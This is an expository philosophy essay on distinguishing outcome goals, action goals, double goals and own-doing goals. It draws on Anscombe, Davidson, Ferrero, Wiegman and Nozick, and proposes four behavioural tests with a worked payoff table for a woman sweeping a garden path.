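# Does an Agent Want an Outcome, an Action, or Both? How to Tell What It Is Trying to Bring About

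## What is the difference between wanting something to happen and wanting to do something?

A goal is what an agent is trying to achieve, and an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or, on some views, a machine. Many goals concern the state of the world. For example, someone might want the house warm or the debt gone and not much mind how that happens. Other goals concern the agent's own activity, as when someone wants to dance or go for a run. Philosophers, psychologists and people who study animal behaviour all try to tell the two apart, but they often find it hard because an animal that wants a burrow may dig in exactly the same way as one that wants to dig.

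The difference determines what would satisfy an agent. A ready-made burrow would satisfy an animal that wants shelter, but not one that wants to dig. The difference also bears on responsibility. Someone who wanted to throw a baseball and someone who wanted a window broken may both break a window. According to *Anscombe's Intention*, from the course God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, before blaming either of them one has to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that they were breaking a window.

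Suppose a woman is sweeping leaves off a garden path because she has guests coming and wants the path clear. Her goal would be met just as well if the wind or a neighbour cleared it. She has an *outcome goal*, which is a goal that some state of the world should hold, however it comes about.

Now suppose she doesn't care about the path. She likes swinging her arms in rhythm, and would continue just as happily if the leaves drifted back behind her. She has an *action goal*, which is a goal of performing a bodily action for its own sake, whatever it causes.

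She may also have a *double goal*, which means that she wants both a clear path and to sweep, and each matters to her even without the other. If the neighbour clears the path first, she has one of the two things she wanted, and she may sweep the yard to get the other.

A double goal is easy to confuse with wanting to clear the path oneself. Perhaps she promised to do it, or is recovering from an illness and wants to have managed it. She then doesn't get what she wants if the neighbour kindly clears the path for her, or if a gale undoes all her sweeping. She has an *own-doing goal*, a goal that an outcome should come about through the agent's own action. A double goal consists of two wants that can come true separately, whereas an own-doing goal is a single want that can fail even when the action and the outcome both occur. If she sweeps feebly while the wind carries off all the leaves, she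 has swept and the path is clear, but she has not cleared it.

In each version she could make the same strokes on the same morning. The versions differ in what she would have done, or settled for, if circumstances had been different.

The contrast goes back to Aristotle, who separated making from doing in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Making has an end beyond the activity, as when builders build for the sake of the house, which remains when the building stops. Doing has its end within it, because acting well is itself the goal. In the *Metaphysics* he draws a related contrast about when an activity is complete. Someone who is seeing something has already seen it, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. Modern philosophers find the same asymmetry in grammar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, a man is buttering toast when a nearby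 scream makes him drop it halfway through, so he was buttering the toast but may never have buttered it.

Aristotle was classifying activities, though, and by "doing" he mainly meant conduct, such as acting justly, rather than sweeping for the pleasure of it. The four goals classify agents by what they want, so the same sweeping can be making for one agent and doing for another.

### Movement, action, result and further effect

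When the woman sweeps, her arms move. Arms also move in spasms, so a *bodily movement* need not be something she does. An *action* is something the agent does, as opposed to something that happens to her. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* contrasts a wink with an eye twitch, and a squirrel that jumps off a tree with one that someone pushes off it.

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes doing something from something merely happening. Donald Davidson, who pioneered the most widely accepted theory, held that an action is a bodily movement that the agent's own beliefs and desires cause and make sense of. Kelley holds that it is a movement the mover controls. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, denies that an action is a movement at all. He argues that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, and that causing a change cannot be the same thing as the change itself, just as killing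 Caesar is not the same thing as Caesar's death.

Hyman's distinction between wanting one's arm to go up and wanting to raise it is useful here, whatever one makes of the metaphysics. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an agent who uses her right arm to shove her paralysed left arm along. The left arm travels the path she had in mind, but its movement is only a result of what she does with the right one. She has succeeded if she wanted the arm moved, but not if she wanted to move it in the ordinary way.

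In "Act and Ability", a chapter of *Norm and Action*, the Finnish philosopher von Wright (1963) distinguished the result of an act from its consequences. The *result* is the change that the description of the act already contains. Someone has opened a window only if the window is then open, at least for a short time. A consequence, or *further effect*, is only caused by the act and may not occur. Opening the window usually cools the room, but sometimes the room gets warmer. When someone clears the path, the result is a clear path, while the guests' safe footing and a beetle's loss of cover are further effects.

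What counts as the result of an action depends on how the action is described. If we describe what the person at the window did as "cooling the room", the lower temperature becomes the result, even though the person may have made exactly the same movements. On von Wright's account, which description fits depends partly on what the agent intended, so we can't identify the goal from the verb alone. He also separates acts, which bring about a change, from activities like running, which go on for a time and need not change anything in the world. "Sweeping" is especially ambiguous because it can describe either an act or an activity.

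His analysis helps to explain how a favour can ruin an own-doing goal. An act needs an opportunity. One cannot open an open door, and if a spring pulls the door open whenever it closes, there is no such act as opening that door. A neighbour who clears the path at dawn likewise leaves nothing to clear. (There may still be such a thing as keeping it clear. Von Wright counts preserving a state that would otherwise lapse as an act too.)

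Cases with two simultaneous causes are harder. If someone shoots a man at the moment he dies of a stroke, the shooter has not killed him. But if two people shoot him at once, and either shot would have been enough, von Wright holds that each killed him, individually and not jointly. By that reasoning, if a sweeper and her neighbour push the same heap of leaves at once, each hard enough to move it alone, the sweeper has still moved it herself. It is less clear that this would satisfy her, because someone with an own-doing goal may also want to have been needed.

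### One event, many descriptions

The best-known example in this literature is from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. In doing so he pumps water, refills a house's supply and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people inside. Anscombe took these to be several descriptions of one action. On her view, the action is intentional under the descriptions that match what the man means to do, but not under others, such as scaring a squirrel he never noticed. Likewise, the sweeper's action can be described as moving her arms, sweeping, clearing a path and, though she doesn't know it, waking the baby next door.

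Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, count a separate action for each property, so that the pumping and the poisoning are two actions. Anscombe replied that this is like counting the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men. Her own view, that there is only one action, has awkward consequences too, because the man moved his hands before he poisoned anybody, and nothing can come before itself. The count matters little for telling goals apart, because an agent wants things under some description. The sweeper can care about what she does as clearing the path and be indifferent to it as moving her arms.

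If people do things by doing other things, it seems the series must begin with something they simply do. Philosophers call this a *basic action*, and the usual candidates are movements of the body. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". On that view, the boundary between action goals and outcome goals would be easy to find, because it would be the skin.

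The distinction between wanting something to happen and wanting to do something is hard to apply to an example that Pears, in *The Appropriate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, takes from Goldman. A practised typist who wants an S strikes the key with a finger of his left hand, and it is unclear whether his basic action is typing the letter or moving the finger. Typing an S involves a typewriter, which is not part of his body. Moving the finger involves only his body, but he may be unable to say which finger he is using, and then it is odd to claim that he meant to move that one. When he was learning, he knew which finger he was using and typed the letter by moving it. With practice, typing the letter became something he could just do.

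Pears resolves the puzzle by distinguishing specific intentions from general ones. The typist specifically intends to type an S but has only a general intention to make whatever movement will lead to it. Similarly, someone who buys matches from a vending machine specifically intends to get the matches and generally intends to set off whatever goes on inside. A maintenance man who opens the machine to find a fault specifically intends each step. Every general intention rests on a specific one, and the basic action is the earliest thing that the agent produces with a specific intention. It need not be a bodily movement, and for a practised sweeper it may well be a stroke of the broom.

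There are other reasons to doubt that the line is sharp. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, asks whether the body includes its hair, its sweat, clothing or tools. "Basic" also has several senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a baseball pitch. The pitch may be basic in one sense, because the pitcher knows of no simpler action by which to do it, but not in another, because she pitches by moving her hands. Michael Thompson has questioned whether any action is basic in this second sense. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone along a line also intentionally pushes it along the first half, and along the first half of that, and so on, so there is always a smaller action by which the agent does the larger one.

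None of this makes action goals unreal, but it does mean that "she just wants to sweep" is an incomplete report. One woman might be happy swinging her empty hands, another needs the weight of the broom, and a third needs leaves that rustle. Anyone who attributes an action goal has to say how much of the world the action takes in. (Whether even the barest movement is one more thing that happens in the world, which would make action goals a special sort of outcome goal, is a separate dispute.)

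### Effects, functions and habits

Most of what an action brings about is not its goal. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, imagine a woman, Lucina, waving her arms in the street. She may attract attention, hail a taxi and exercise her body, but only one or some of these outcomes are goals of her waving. They note that "goal" can mean either the outcome at which an action aims or the state of mind that directs the action toward it. They use the first sense, in which an outcome can be a goal even if an observer knows nothing about the agent's mind.

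Foreseeing an effect does not make it a goal. Anscombe considers a man who knows he is pumping poisoned water and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If he is sincere, he was not pumping in order to poison anyone. But Anscombe did not think that people can settle what they intended just by saying so. On Millgram's (2026) reading of her in *The Intention of Intention*, it would be socially unworkable if a man could escape a murder charge by declaring that he had only meant to earn his wages.

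An agent may welcome an effect of an action without acting for the sake of that effect. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia draws from work by Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would still have eaten it if it had not been delicious, but she would have left it if it had not been healthy. Both facts were reasons to eat it, but she ate it only because it was healthy.

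A biological function is different from a want. Digging may have the function of providing shelter, because animals that dug survived and left offspring, while the animal itself wants only to dig. Sinigaglia and Butterfill mention the idea that an action might be directed at an outcome simply by having such a function, but that is not enough for wanting. Kelley identifies what is missing by asking whether an action succeeds by the agent's own lights. A sunflower's growth towards the sun meets a need and can be described as goal-directed, but the plant has no standard of its own by which the growth could succeed. Ordinary verbs don't show whether an agent wants an outcome, since, as Hyman observes, "build" means the same whether Paul builds a shed or wasps build a nest. Animals with some control over what they do fall between plants and people. Harry Frankfurt's example was a spider crossing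 a table, whose leg movements, he thought, have a purpose for the spider itself.

A habit can look like an action goal. A habit here means a learned response that a situation triggers, regardless of how much the agent currently values the result. A man might sweep a path every Saturday because the broom is by the door, and keep doing so after people stop using the path. He may not enjoy sweeping or want to do it at all.

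### Means and ends, level by level

If you ask someone why they are doing something, they often answer with a wider description of the same action, and you can then ask why they are doing that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives a version of Anscombe's case in which a man is moving his arm because he is pumping, and pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. Anscombe ordered such descriptions so that each one states the intention behind the one before it. Anything in the middle of the order, such as pumping, is both an end for what comes before it and a means to what comes after it.

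Whether an agent wants an outcome or an action depends on which level of its goals we are asking about. Suppose a woman sweeps a path because her doctor told her to exercise. She would sweep it even if it were already clear, so someone who thought only about the path might conclude that her goal is the action of sweeping. But she sweeps in order to be fit, which is an outcome, and she would stop sweeping if a pill could make her fit. The woman who promised to clear the path is different. She would gladly borrow a leaf blower because she doesn't care about sweeping, but she wants to be the one who clears the path.

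An agent can also do one thing as a means to another even when the second causes the first. Pears describes a physiologist who wants to send a particular impulse down a nerve in order to record it, and finds he can do so only by clenching his fist. The impulse causes the clenching, but he clenches his fist as a means to producing the impulse.

For Anscombe, such a chain naturally ends with an answer that says what is desirable about the thing wanted, after which "What for?" no longer makes sense. She rejected the Aristotelian argument that a person's chains must all lead to one final end. She also allowed that people sometimes act for no particular reason, though she denied that all action could be like that. A chain can also include a goal that the agent doesn't know how to bring about. The pumper hopes that killing the people in the house, who are members of the government, will bring about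 a utopia, but he has no working idea how it would. Millgram therefore places the utopia outside the action, as something the man hopes for but is not yet doing anything to produce. For the sweeper, the answer that ends the questioning is the one that matters. That answer can be "I like to see the path clear" or "I like the feel of the broom", and she may sincerely give both.

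## Is doing something for its own sake just one more outcome?

A woman who dances because she likes dancing may want an outcome, even though she seems to want only to dance and not for the world to be any particular way. If she gets her wish, it will be true that she is dancing, and she could want this to be true just as she might want the room to be warm or a debt to be gone. An action goal would then be an outcome goal whose outcome is something the agent does.

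Davidson's theory, that beliefs and desires cause actions and make sense of them, implies that wanting to do something for its own sake is wanting one more outcome. In *The Structure of Orthonomy* (2004), Michael Smith, who defends the theory, calls it the standard story and traces it back to David Hume. On this account, the agent desires an end, which is a way the world could be, and believes that a movement she can make directly has a suitable chance of making the world that way. Someone flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. If she also likes flipping switches, the account can include that only as a desire for a world in which she flips one.

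### Wanting to walk and wanting that I walk

Hurley (2018), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, identifies three claims in the standard account. The first is that desires and beliefs make sense of actions. The second is that we can always put those desires in the form "I want that such-and-such". The third is that what the agent wants is always the state of affairs described in the "that" clause.

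Wanting to build a house fits this pattern well enough, since the builder wants the building project to succeed and buys timber as a means to it. Wanting to go for a walk fits less well, but defenders of the account reply that the walker wants it to be the case that she walks. Wayne Sumner describes the object of this want as "the state of affairs which consists in your doing it", and Thomas Nagel treated performing an act as a "degenerate case" of promoting its occurrence. The case is degenerate because the walk is both the outcome and the means of bringing it about.

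Hurley objects that, on this view, a mother who wants to go for a walk has the same sort of desire as a mother who wants her son to go for one. Each wants to make a walk happen, and the desires differ only in who walks. That is a strange description of the first mother. In an example Hurley takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, fine weather is a reason to go for a walk but hardly a reason to bring it about that one goes.

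Hurley's main concern is ethics. If every reason for acting is a reason to make some state of affairs hold, that leads easily to consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on how good the resulting state of affairs is. Someone who keeps a promise then seems to be producing an instance of promise-keeping, and it becomes hard to say why she shouldn't break this promise if that would lead her to keep several others. Most people who keep promises don't think of them that way. The objection has less force for dancing, since a keen dancer may well skip tonight's class to rest her ankle so that she can dance more next month.

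Hurley's own solution is to accept the first two claims and reject the third, using a distinction from Talbot Brewer. According to *strong propositionalism*, what a person wants is always that some proposition be true. According to *weak propositionalism*, there is always a proposition that is true exactly when the person gets what she wants, but that proposition need not be what she wants. On the weak view, "that I dance" is true exactly when the dancer gets what she wants, but what she wants is to dance.

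The weak view may even be closer to the original theory. In *Emotion and Action*, Pacherie (2002) describes Davidson's version as one in which the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and believes that a particular action has it. The property might be that the action brings about some result, but it could presumably also be that the action is a dance, in which case wanting to dance would not have to be restated as wanting an outcome.

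Even on the weak view, it matters what goes into the "that" clause. Pacherie repeats a case in which a man intends to get down on his knees to propose marriage. As he thinks about it, emotion overwhelms him, his legs go weak and he sinks to the floor. He is on his knees, and his own desire and intention put him there, but he hasn't knelt. If he wanted to kneel, the clause has to be "that I kneel". So we can turn a desire to act into a desire for a state of affairs only if that state of affairs includes an action.

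### Intending to and intending that

The case for treating actions as a special kind of object looks stronger for intentions than for desires. People can desire almost anything, perhaps even things they know to be impossible, but it is odd to say someone intends that the sun come out. Annette Baier wrote in 1976 that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions". Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, calls this the *own action condition*. Those who accept it think that someone who "intends that the path be clear" really intends to do whatever it takes to get it clear.

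Michael Thompson holds a similar view for a deeper reason. According to Setiya's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson thinks that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. One can only be on the way to doing things that can be done, and a mere state of affairs can't be done. Vermazen's *Objects of intention* (1993) also discusses what people can intend.

If Baier is right, the dancer's goal doesn't reduce to an outcome, but the distinction between action goals and outcome goals becomes hard to defend, because every intention would be an intention to act. A woman who sweeps only because she wants a clear path would still be aiming at her own clearing of it, and we could not easily say how she differs from a woman who insists on clearing it herself.

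Ferrero rejects the condition by separating what an intention aims at from what counts as carrying it out. If the sweeper wants the path clear and the wind clears it, her desire is satisfied, but she hasn't carried out an intention, because the path didn't become clear through anything she did. Ferrero argues that every intention, whatever its goal, succeeds only through the agent's own guidance. Since this is true of all intentions, it can't be part of what this particular one aims at, so the example doesn't show that the sweeper was aiming at her own achievement. The guidance may be very slight. An agent can carry out an intention by watching events go the right way, ready to step in but never having to.

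Ferrero gives the example of someone who intends to be at a party. In the first version, he doesn't mind how he gets there, even if a friend carries him in asleep. In the second, he plans to drive because that is the sensible way to travel, but he would accept a lift. In the third, he wants to show off his new car and has no interest in being at the party unless he drives there. He might say "I intend to drive to the party" in both the second and third versions, but driving there himself is part of his goal only in the third. Ferrero thinks that performances such as dancing a tango or playing a piano sonata are often part of the goal in the same way.

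Ferrero writes all three intentions with "that". The last becomes an intention that the agent be at the party by way of his driving. Ferrero therefore accepts the reduction as a point about grammar. But he still needs separate forms for driving as a means and driving as part of the goal, so his notation preserves the distinction that the reduction seemed to threaten.

Ferrero also accepts much of Thompson's view of one's own actions. When I intend to dance, the intending and the dancing are normally stages of one continuous process, whereas when I intend that you dance, the dancing is a separate action that you have to take up and guide. Ferrero describes an exception, in which a man wants to exercise tomorrow for his health but expects to be too lazy. He sets up a device that will manipulate him into exercising, and so treats his later self much as he would treat another person. This suits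 him because he wants health, and he can get it as long as his body goes through the exercise.

### Kicking the door

If the standard account is right, an agent who acts intentionally always wants some state of affairs, even if it is only that the action itself occurs. Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that this is false. Her examples include gouging out the eyes in a portrait of someone one hates, kicking a door that refuses to shut, and rolling around in a dead spouse's clothes (reported in Wiegman 2022, *Emotional Actions Without Goals*). She calls these *arational* actions. The agent does them intentionally and would not do them without the emotion, but no true statement of the form "she did it in order to..." shows what the agent saw in doing it.

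Smith answers that anger gives a person a desire to kick the door, and that this desire explains the kick. Wiegman points out that such answers are hard to refute, because people can stretch the word "goal" to cover almost anything, including what a thermostat does. He therefore develops a theory of what a goal is from Smith's own remarks.

On Wiegman's theory, a goal is a single representation that sets both the standard by which the agent selects what to do and the condition under which the behaviour has succeeded. Someone who wants a cold beer walks to the refrigerator if she knows there is beer in it and does something else if she knows there is none. Once she has drunk the beer, that goal no longer explains what she does. If one mental process selects the behaviour and another determines when it ends, the agent may be acting without a goal.

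Wiegman thinks anger often works this way, and he draws on experiments about triggered displaced aggression. The experimenters gave half the participants difficult anagrams to solve while jarring music played and someone in a frustrated voice kept telling them to speak up. The others got easy anagrams, soft music and neutral interruptions. Then half the participants met an assistant who misread some of the prompts and politely told them that they had done worse than average. Finally, all the participants evaluated the assistant, believing that this would affect his or her chances of a summer internship. Only those who had experienced both the earlier provocation and the assistant's mistakes gave a negative evaluation.

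It is hard to name an outcome they were after. They can't simply have been punishing the assistant's mistakes, since calm participants let the same mistakes pass. Wanting to recover the standing they had lost to the rude experimenter doesn't seem to explain their behavior either, because provoked participants whose assistant made no mistakes should have wanted that too. Wiegman proposes that one part of anger detects that somebody is treating the agent badly or blocking her goals, and another pushes her to act against whoever seems to be in the way. The second part can work without information about who set off the first, so the agent may attack someone even though doing so won't put right what made her angry.

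The experiments fit this model but don't establish it. They show that an earlier provocation changes how people treat a third person, but those people may have briefly wanted to hurt somebody and found the assistant a convenient target. The model does show a risk in reasoning by elimination. Even if an observer rules out every outcome for which a man might be kicking a door, it doesn't follow that he wanted to kick it for its own sake, because he may have had no goal of either kind. The same may be true of calmer behaviour. Pacherie borrows an example from John Searle in which someone puzzling over a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces the room. The pacing is something he does, but no earlier desire or purpose prompted it.

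### Activities with no end point

Wiegman holds that goal-directed behaviour should normally stop once the agent registers that she has reached her goal. The dancer is an awkward case for this theory, because if her goal is to dance, she reaches it within a few steps but carries on.

She carries on because dancing, like the seeing in Aristotle's example, is complete at every moment and so has no point at which it is finished. O’Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, uses Aristotle's Greek terms to contrast a *kinesis*, which has a definite end point, with an *energeia*, which contains nothing that ever justifies stopping it. Setiya discusses the same contrast in his book *Midlife*, using the linguists' words *telic* and *atelic*. Walking home is telic because arriving home completes it, while strolling is atelic because the stroller eventually stops without having had anything to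 complete. Setiya adds that people who value a telic activity are always working to bring something they value to an end, which isn't true of people who value strolling.

A stroller's steps have a purpose, even though she doesn't seem to be trying to reach any final state. Thompson's work suggests that the purpose comes from the larger action the steps belong to. *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone chopping nuts because she is making a salad. The chopping is explained by a larger action that is already under way and that the chopping is part of. In the same way, a stroller puts one foot in front of the other because she is strolling, and we can explain this without mentioning a destination. Candace Vogler, whom the entry discusses alongside Thompson, has a view that fits this. She says that a reason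 for doing something is usually that it is a step towards the point where one's action ends or a part of the larger whole. Making a salad has an end point, so it would be irrational to go on chopping nuts for it after it is finished, whereas a footstep in a stroll can only be a part of the whole.

Someone who thinks that action goals are really outcome goals can reply that the dancer wants it to be true that she is dancing, not that she has danced. She wants this to stay true for a while, just as someone might want a room to stay warm. Wiegman allows for goals that people never fully realise, such as keeping oneself in the best physical condition. The reply seems good, and it means that lacking an end point doesn't make something an action goal. Keeping a path clear all autumn has no end point either, but a neighbour could do it for you. Conversely, a pianist may play a sonata purely for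 the sake of playing, even though it has a last bar.

### Wanting only the feeling

On a different reduction, the dancer wants the feeling that dancing gives her. Wiegman raises the similar possibility that a person with a pleasant emotion acts to prolong the pleasant feeling. Unlike rewriting "to dance" as "that I dance", the claim about feelings predicts something about what the dancer would choose. If it is true, dancing is only her way of getting the feeling, and she should accept any other way that works as well.

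In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, an *experience machine* that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. Once inside, she believes it is really happening. Nozick expected his readers not to want to plug in for life, and his first reason was that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

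We can offer the dancer a smaller version, in which she lies still while the machine gives her the music, the effort in her legs, the pressure of a partner's hand and all the pleasure she usually gets. If she would take this as gladly as a real dance, she wants a feeling, which is an outcome like any other. If she would turn it down, she wants something more than the feeling.

But she might turn it down for reasons that have nothing to do with dancing. Nozick's machine takes over a person's whole life, so anyone who refuses may be thinking of her children, or wondering whether the machine will break down. Limiting the offer to a single evening removes some of these reasons. Even then she may dislike being deceived, or want the exercise, or want other people to see her dance. Her refusal shows that she wants something besides the feeling, but we need to ask further questions to find out whether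 that something is dancing.

People may also refuse because they prefer the life they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it for their real lives. If contact with reality were what mattered to them, they should have wanted to leave, but many said they would stay. When he added that their real life was in a prison, the great majority said they would stay. The result weakens Nozick's case, but it doesn't show that people care only about experience, because somebody who leaves the machine also loses a home and people she takes to be her friends.

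A hedonist, who thinks that people only ever pursue pleasure, could also reply that the dancer refuses the tank because the thought of lying in it while seeming to dance is unpleasant. That may be her reason. But a hedonist who would explain every possible choice this way no longer predicts what the dancer would choose, and the claim about feelings is then as empty as the rewriting with "that".

In the eighteenth century Joseph Butler gave a reason to doubt that we always want things for the pleasure they bring. He argued that many pleasures come from getting something we already wanted, and in those cases the original want can't have been for the pleasure. This fits a woman who has longed for years to dance and is delighted to be doing it at last. It fits less well if she was pulled onto the dance floor, found that dancing felt wonderful and has danced every week since, because she may now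 be dancing for the feeling.

The thought experiment is more convincing here than in its most familiar use, in arguments about what makes a life go well. There, critics can object that people may refuse something that would be good for them. That objection doesn't matter here because we only want to know what the dancer wants. The remaining worry is that she may be wrong about what she would choose, since nobody has offered her the machine.

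Suppose we write every goal as a "that" clause. One woman wants that there be dancing at her wedding, another wants that she have the feeling of dancing, and a third wants that she dance. The guests can give the first woman what she wants while she sits and watches, and the machine could do so for the second. We can call the third woman's goal an outcome too, but only her own dancing can bring it about.

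## Would the agent be satisfied if the outcome came about another way?

Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card and never go around it. William James pointed this out in 1890 and compared the filings with Romeo, who would climb over a wall between him and Juliet or look for another way to reach her. Romeo has a fixed end and changes his path to reach it, while the filings have a fixed path that leads to the magnet only if nothing blocks it.

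James took the choice of means to a future end as the mark of a mind. He contrasted air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, with a frog, which swims back down and escapes under the rim. He also described experiments in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot and, after they amputated that foot, often used the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the headless frog was acting for a purpose, but James left open whether they were right.

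Romeo's climb shows that he isn't merely set on walking in a straight line, but it is consistent with more than one goal. If he wants to be with Juliet, he would be just as happy if she climbed over to him or the wall fell down. If he wants to win her by his own daring, he will also climb the wall, but he would be disappointed to find the gate open. James changed only the route, so Romeo still had to make the journey himself. To tell which goal he has, we have to let the outcome happen without any effort from him, or let him make the effort without getting the outcome.

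### Four tests

Four tests can help separate an action from its outcome. In the *free-delivery test*, we provide the outcome in advance and see whether the agent still takes the action. In the *blocked-outcome test*, we let the agent act but prevent the outcome, and see whether it keeps acting. In the *choice test*, we let the agent choose between receiving the outcome without taking the action and taking the action to produce it. In the *acceptance test*, we make the action unavailable and see whether the agent accepts the outcome when the alternative is nothing.

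We can apply all four tests to the woman who sweeps her garden path. In the free-delivery test, a neighbour clears the path at dawn. In the blocked-outcome test, the wind blows the leaves back as fast as she sweeps them, and she knows it will all day. In the choice test, the neighbour offers to clear the path, and she can let him or do it herself. In the acceptance test, she has sprained her wrist and can't sweep, and the neighbour asks whether he should clear the path or leave it.

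Her goal and the effort involved determine what she will do. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each thing she values is worth 3 and the effort of sweeping subtracts 1. She believes what we tell her about each situation and does whatever gives her the highest total.

If she has an outcome goal, a clear path is worth 3 to her no matter who clears it. Once the neighbour has cleared it, staying indoors leaves her with 3 and sweeping leaves her with 2, so she stays indoors. When the wind keeps undoing her work, sweeping leaves her with −1 and stopping with 0, so she stops. If she can choose who clears the path, she lets the neighbour do it, because that leaves her with 3 instead of 2. With a sprained wrist, she accepts his offer because 3 is better than 0.

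If she has an action goal, sweeping itself is worth 3 to her, or 2 after subtracting the effort. She gets that 2 whether the path is already clear or will never be clear, so she sweeps in both cases. Given the choice, she sweeps, and when she can't, she doesn't care whether the neighbour clears the path.

If she has a double goal, the clear path and the sweeping are worth 3 each. On a path the neighbour has already cleared, she gets a net 5 if she sweeps and 3 if she doesn't. Sweeping against the wind still gets her a net 2. She chooses to clear the path herself, for 5 instead of 3, but with a sprained wrist she gladly accepts the neighbour's help.

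If she has an own-doing goal, she gets 3 only when her own sweeping clears the path. She stops when the neighbour's early start leaves her nothing to clear or the wind prevents her from clearing anything, because sweeping would then leave her with −1. Given the choice, she clears the path herself, which leaves her with 2, rather than letting the neighbour do it, which would leave her with 0. If she can't sweep, she gains nothing from his offer.

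| Goal | Free-delivery test | Blocked-outcome test | Choice test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | Stops | Stops | Chooses free delivery | Accepts |
| Action goal | Continues | Continues | Chooses doing | Is indifferent |
| Double goal | Continues | Continues | Chooses doing | Accepts |
| Own-doing goal | Stops | Stops | Chooses doing | Is indifferent |

No single test separates all four goals, because each test has only two results, but the free-delivery and acceptance tests together do. The free-delivery test shows whether she values sweeping when it achieves nothing, and the acceptance test shows whether she values a clear path when she has no part in clearing it. Someone with an own-doing goal values neither. But someone who wants nothing to do with the path would also stay indoors and be indifferent to the neighbour's offer. The choice test separates these two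 women, because only the one with the own-doing goal picks up her broom while the leaves are still there.

Researchers have provided animals with ready-made nests and burrows, and have offered them free food beside food they had to work for. Their results are harder to interpret than the table, partly because the table values everything at 3 and real agents don't. Suppose our sweeper has a double goal but enjoys sweeping only a little, so that it is worth 0.5 to her and the effort still counts as 1 against it. She will then stop after free delivery, stop when the wind blows, let the neighbour do the work and accept his help, exactly as if she had only an outcome goal. When an agent stops, we learn only that the action isn't worth the effort to it, and the action may still be worth something. We could give her a lighter broom and see whether she then sweeps a path that is already clear. But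 if sweeping took no effort, a woman who only wanted a clear path would have no reason to stop either.

The choice test also depends on how likely the action is to work. With these numbers, a woman with a double goal or an own-doing goal will choose to sweep only if she thinks she has more than one chance in three of clearing the path. If she lets the neighbour do it, that may be only because she doubts she could clear it herself.

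Agents can also combine goals in ways the table leaves out. A woman might want the path clear and also want to clear it herself. Like someone with an own-doing goal, she would stop in the free-delivery and blocked-outcome tests and choose to do the work herself. But she would accept the neighbour's help if she couldn't sweep. This combination may well be more common among people than an own-doing goal alone, since few people who like to do their own tidying are indifferent to the mess.

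### What "satisfied" means

Calling an agent satisfied may mean that it has stopped trying, that it is pleased, or that what it wanted has come true. Any of these can happen without the others. The sweeper may stop to answer the telephone with half the leaves still on the path. A hot bath may please her while the path is still covered. The neighbour may clear the path while she is away, so that what she wanted comes true without her knowing. And when she comes home, the clear path may please her less than she expected.

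According to Baumann in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Bertrand Russell held that some discomfort sets off a kind of behaviour, and that the desire is for whatever state ends that behaviour. Wittgenstein objected that a desire and its object are more closely connected than that, because to have the desire at all is already to want one thing and not another. In his example, a man wants an apple, and somebody punches him in the stomach, which takes away his appetite. On Russell's account, the man must have wanted the punch. Russell might have been expected to see this difficulty because, according to *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, he had earlier used essentially the same argument against James's theory of knowledge.

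In the free-delivery test, we give the agent the outcome and watch whether it stops pursuing it. But an agent can stop without getting what it wanted. A punch would stop the hungry man from looking for apples just as well as an apple would. So we also have to check that the agent doesn't stop when we interrupt it in some other way, or give it something equally pleasant but unrelated to its supposed goal.

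### Getting what you want without doing what you intended

John Searle used "satisfied" only in the sense of coming true. *Intention and action* (1983) starts from the idea that a belief is satisfied if the world is as the belief represents it, a desire if what it represents happens, and an intention if the agent performs the action it represents. In an example from Kissine's *Direction of Fit* (2007), my desire for a glass of water is satisfied however I get one. But my intention to lift my arm isn't satisfied if someone hoists it with a rope and pulley. Searle therefore added that the intention must itself cause the movement, and in the right way.

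This difference between desires and intentions is easy to mistake for the difference between outcome goals and own-doing goals. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, mentions Searle's example of a man who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas. Suppose he loses the weight because he catches flu. He hasn't carried out his intention, but he has what he wanted if he only wanted to be thinner, and not if he wanted to prove that he could stick to a diet. As Ferrero argued, every intention requires something from the agent, so we can't tell whether the agent had an own-doing goal from the fact that an intention was not carried out. We need to know whether anything the agent wanted is still missing.

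Even when an agent causes the outcome it wants, it may not have carried out its plan. Stout (2005), in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, retells a case that Roderick Chisholm published in 1966. A man wants to murder his uncle for the inheritance. While he is driving, this wish agitates him so much that he can no longer steer properly, and he runs over and kills a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. The nephew wanted the money, so it would have suited him just as well if his uncle had died in his sleep. The accident fulfills his desire for his uncle's death, but he hasn't carried out his plan to murder him.

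Suppose instead that his motive is revenge, so he wants to kill his uncle himself. In a sense he has, because he was driving the car, and his wish to kill even helped cause the crash. But he would probably feel cheated, because he had no idea whom he was hitting. So an own-doing goal usually requires more than the agent's movements causing the outcome.

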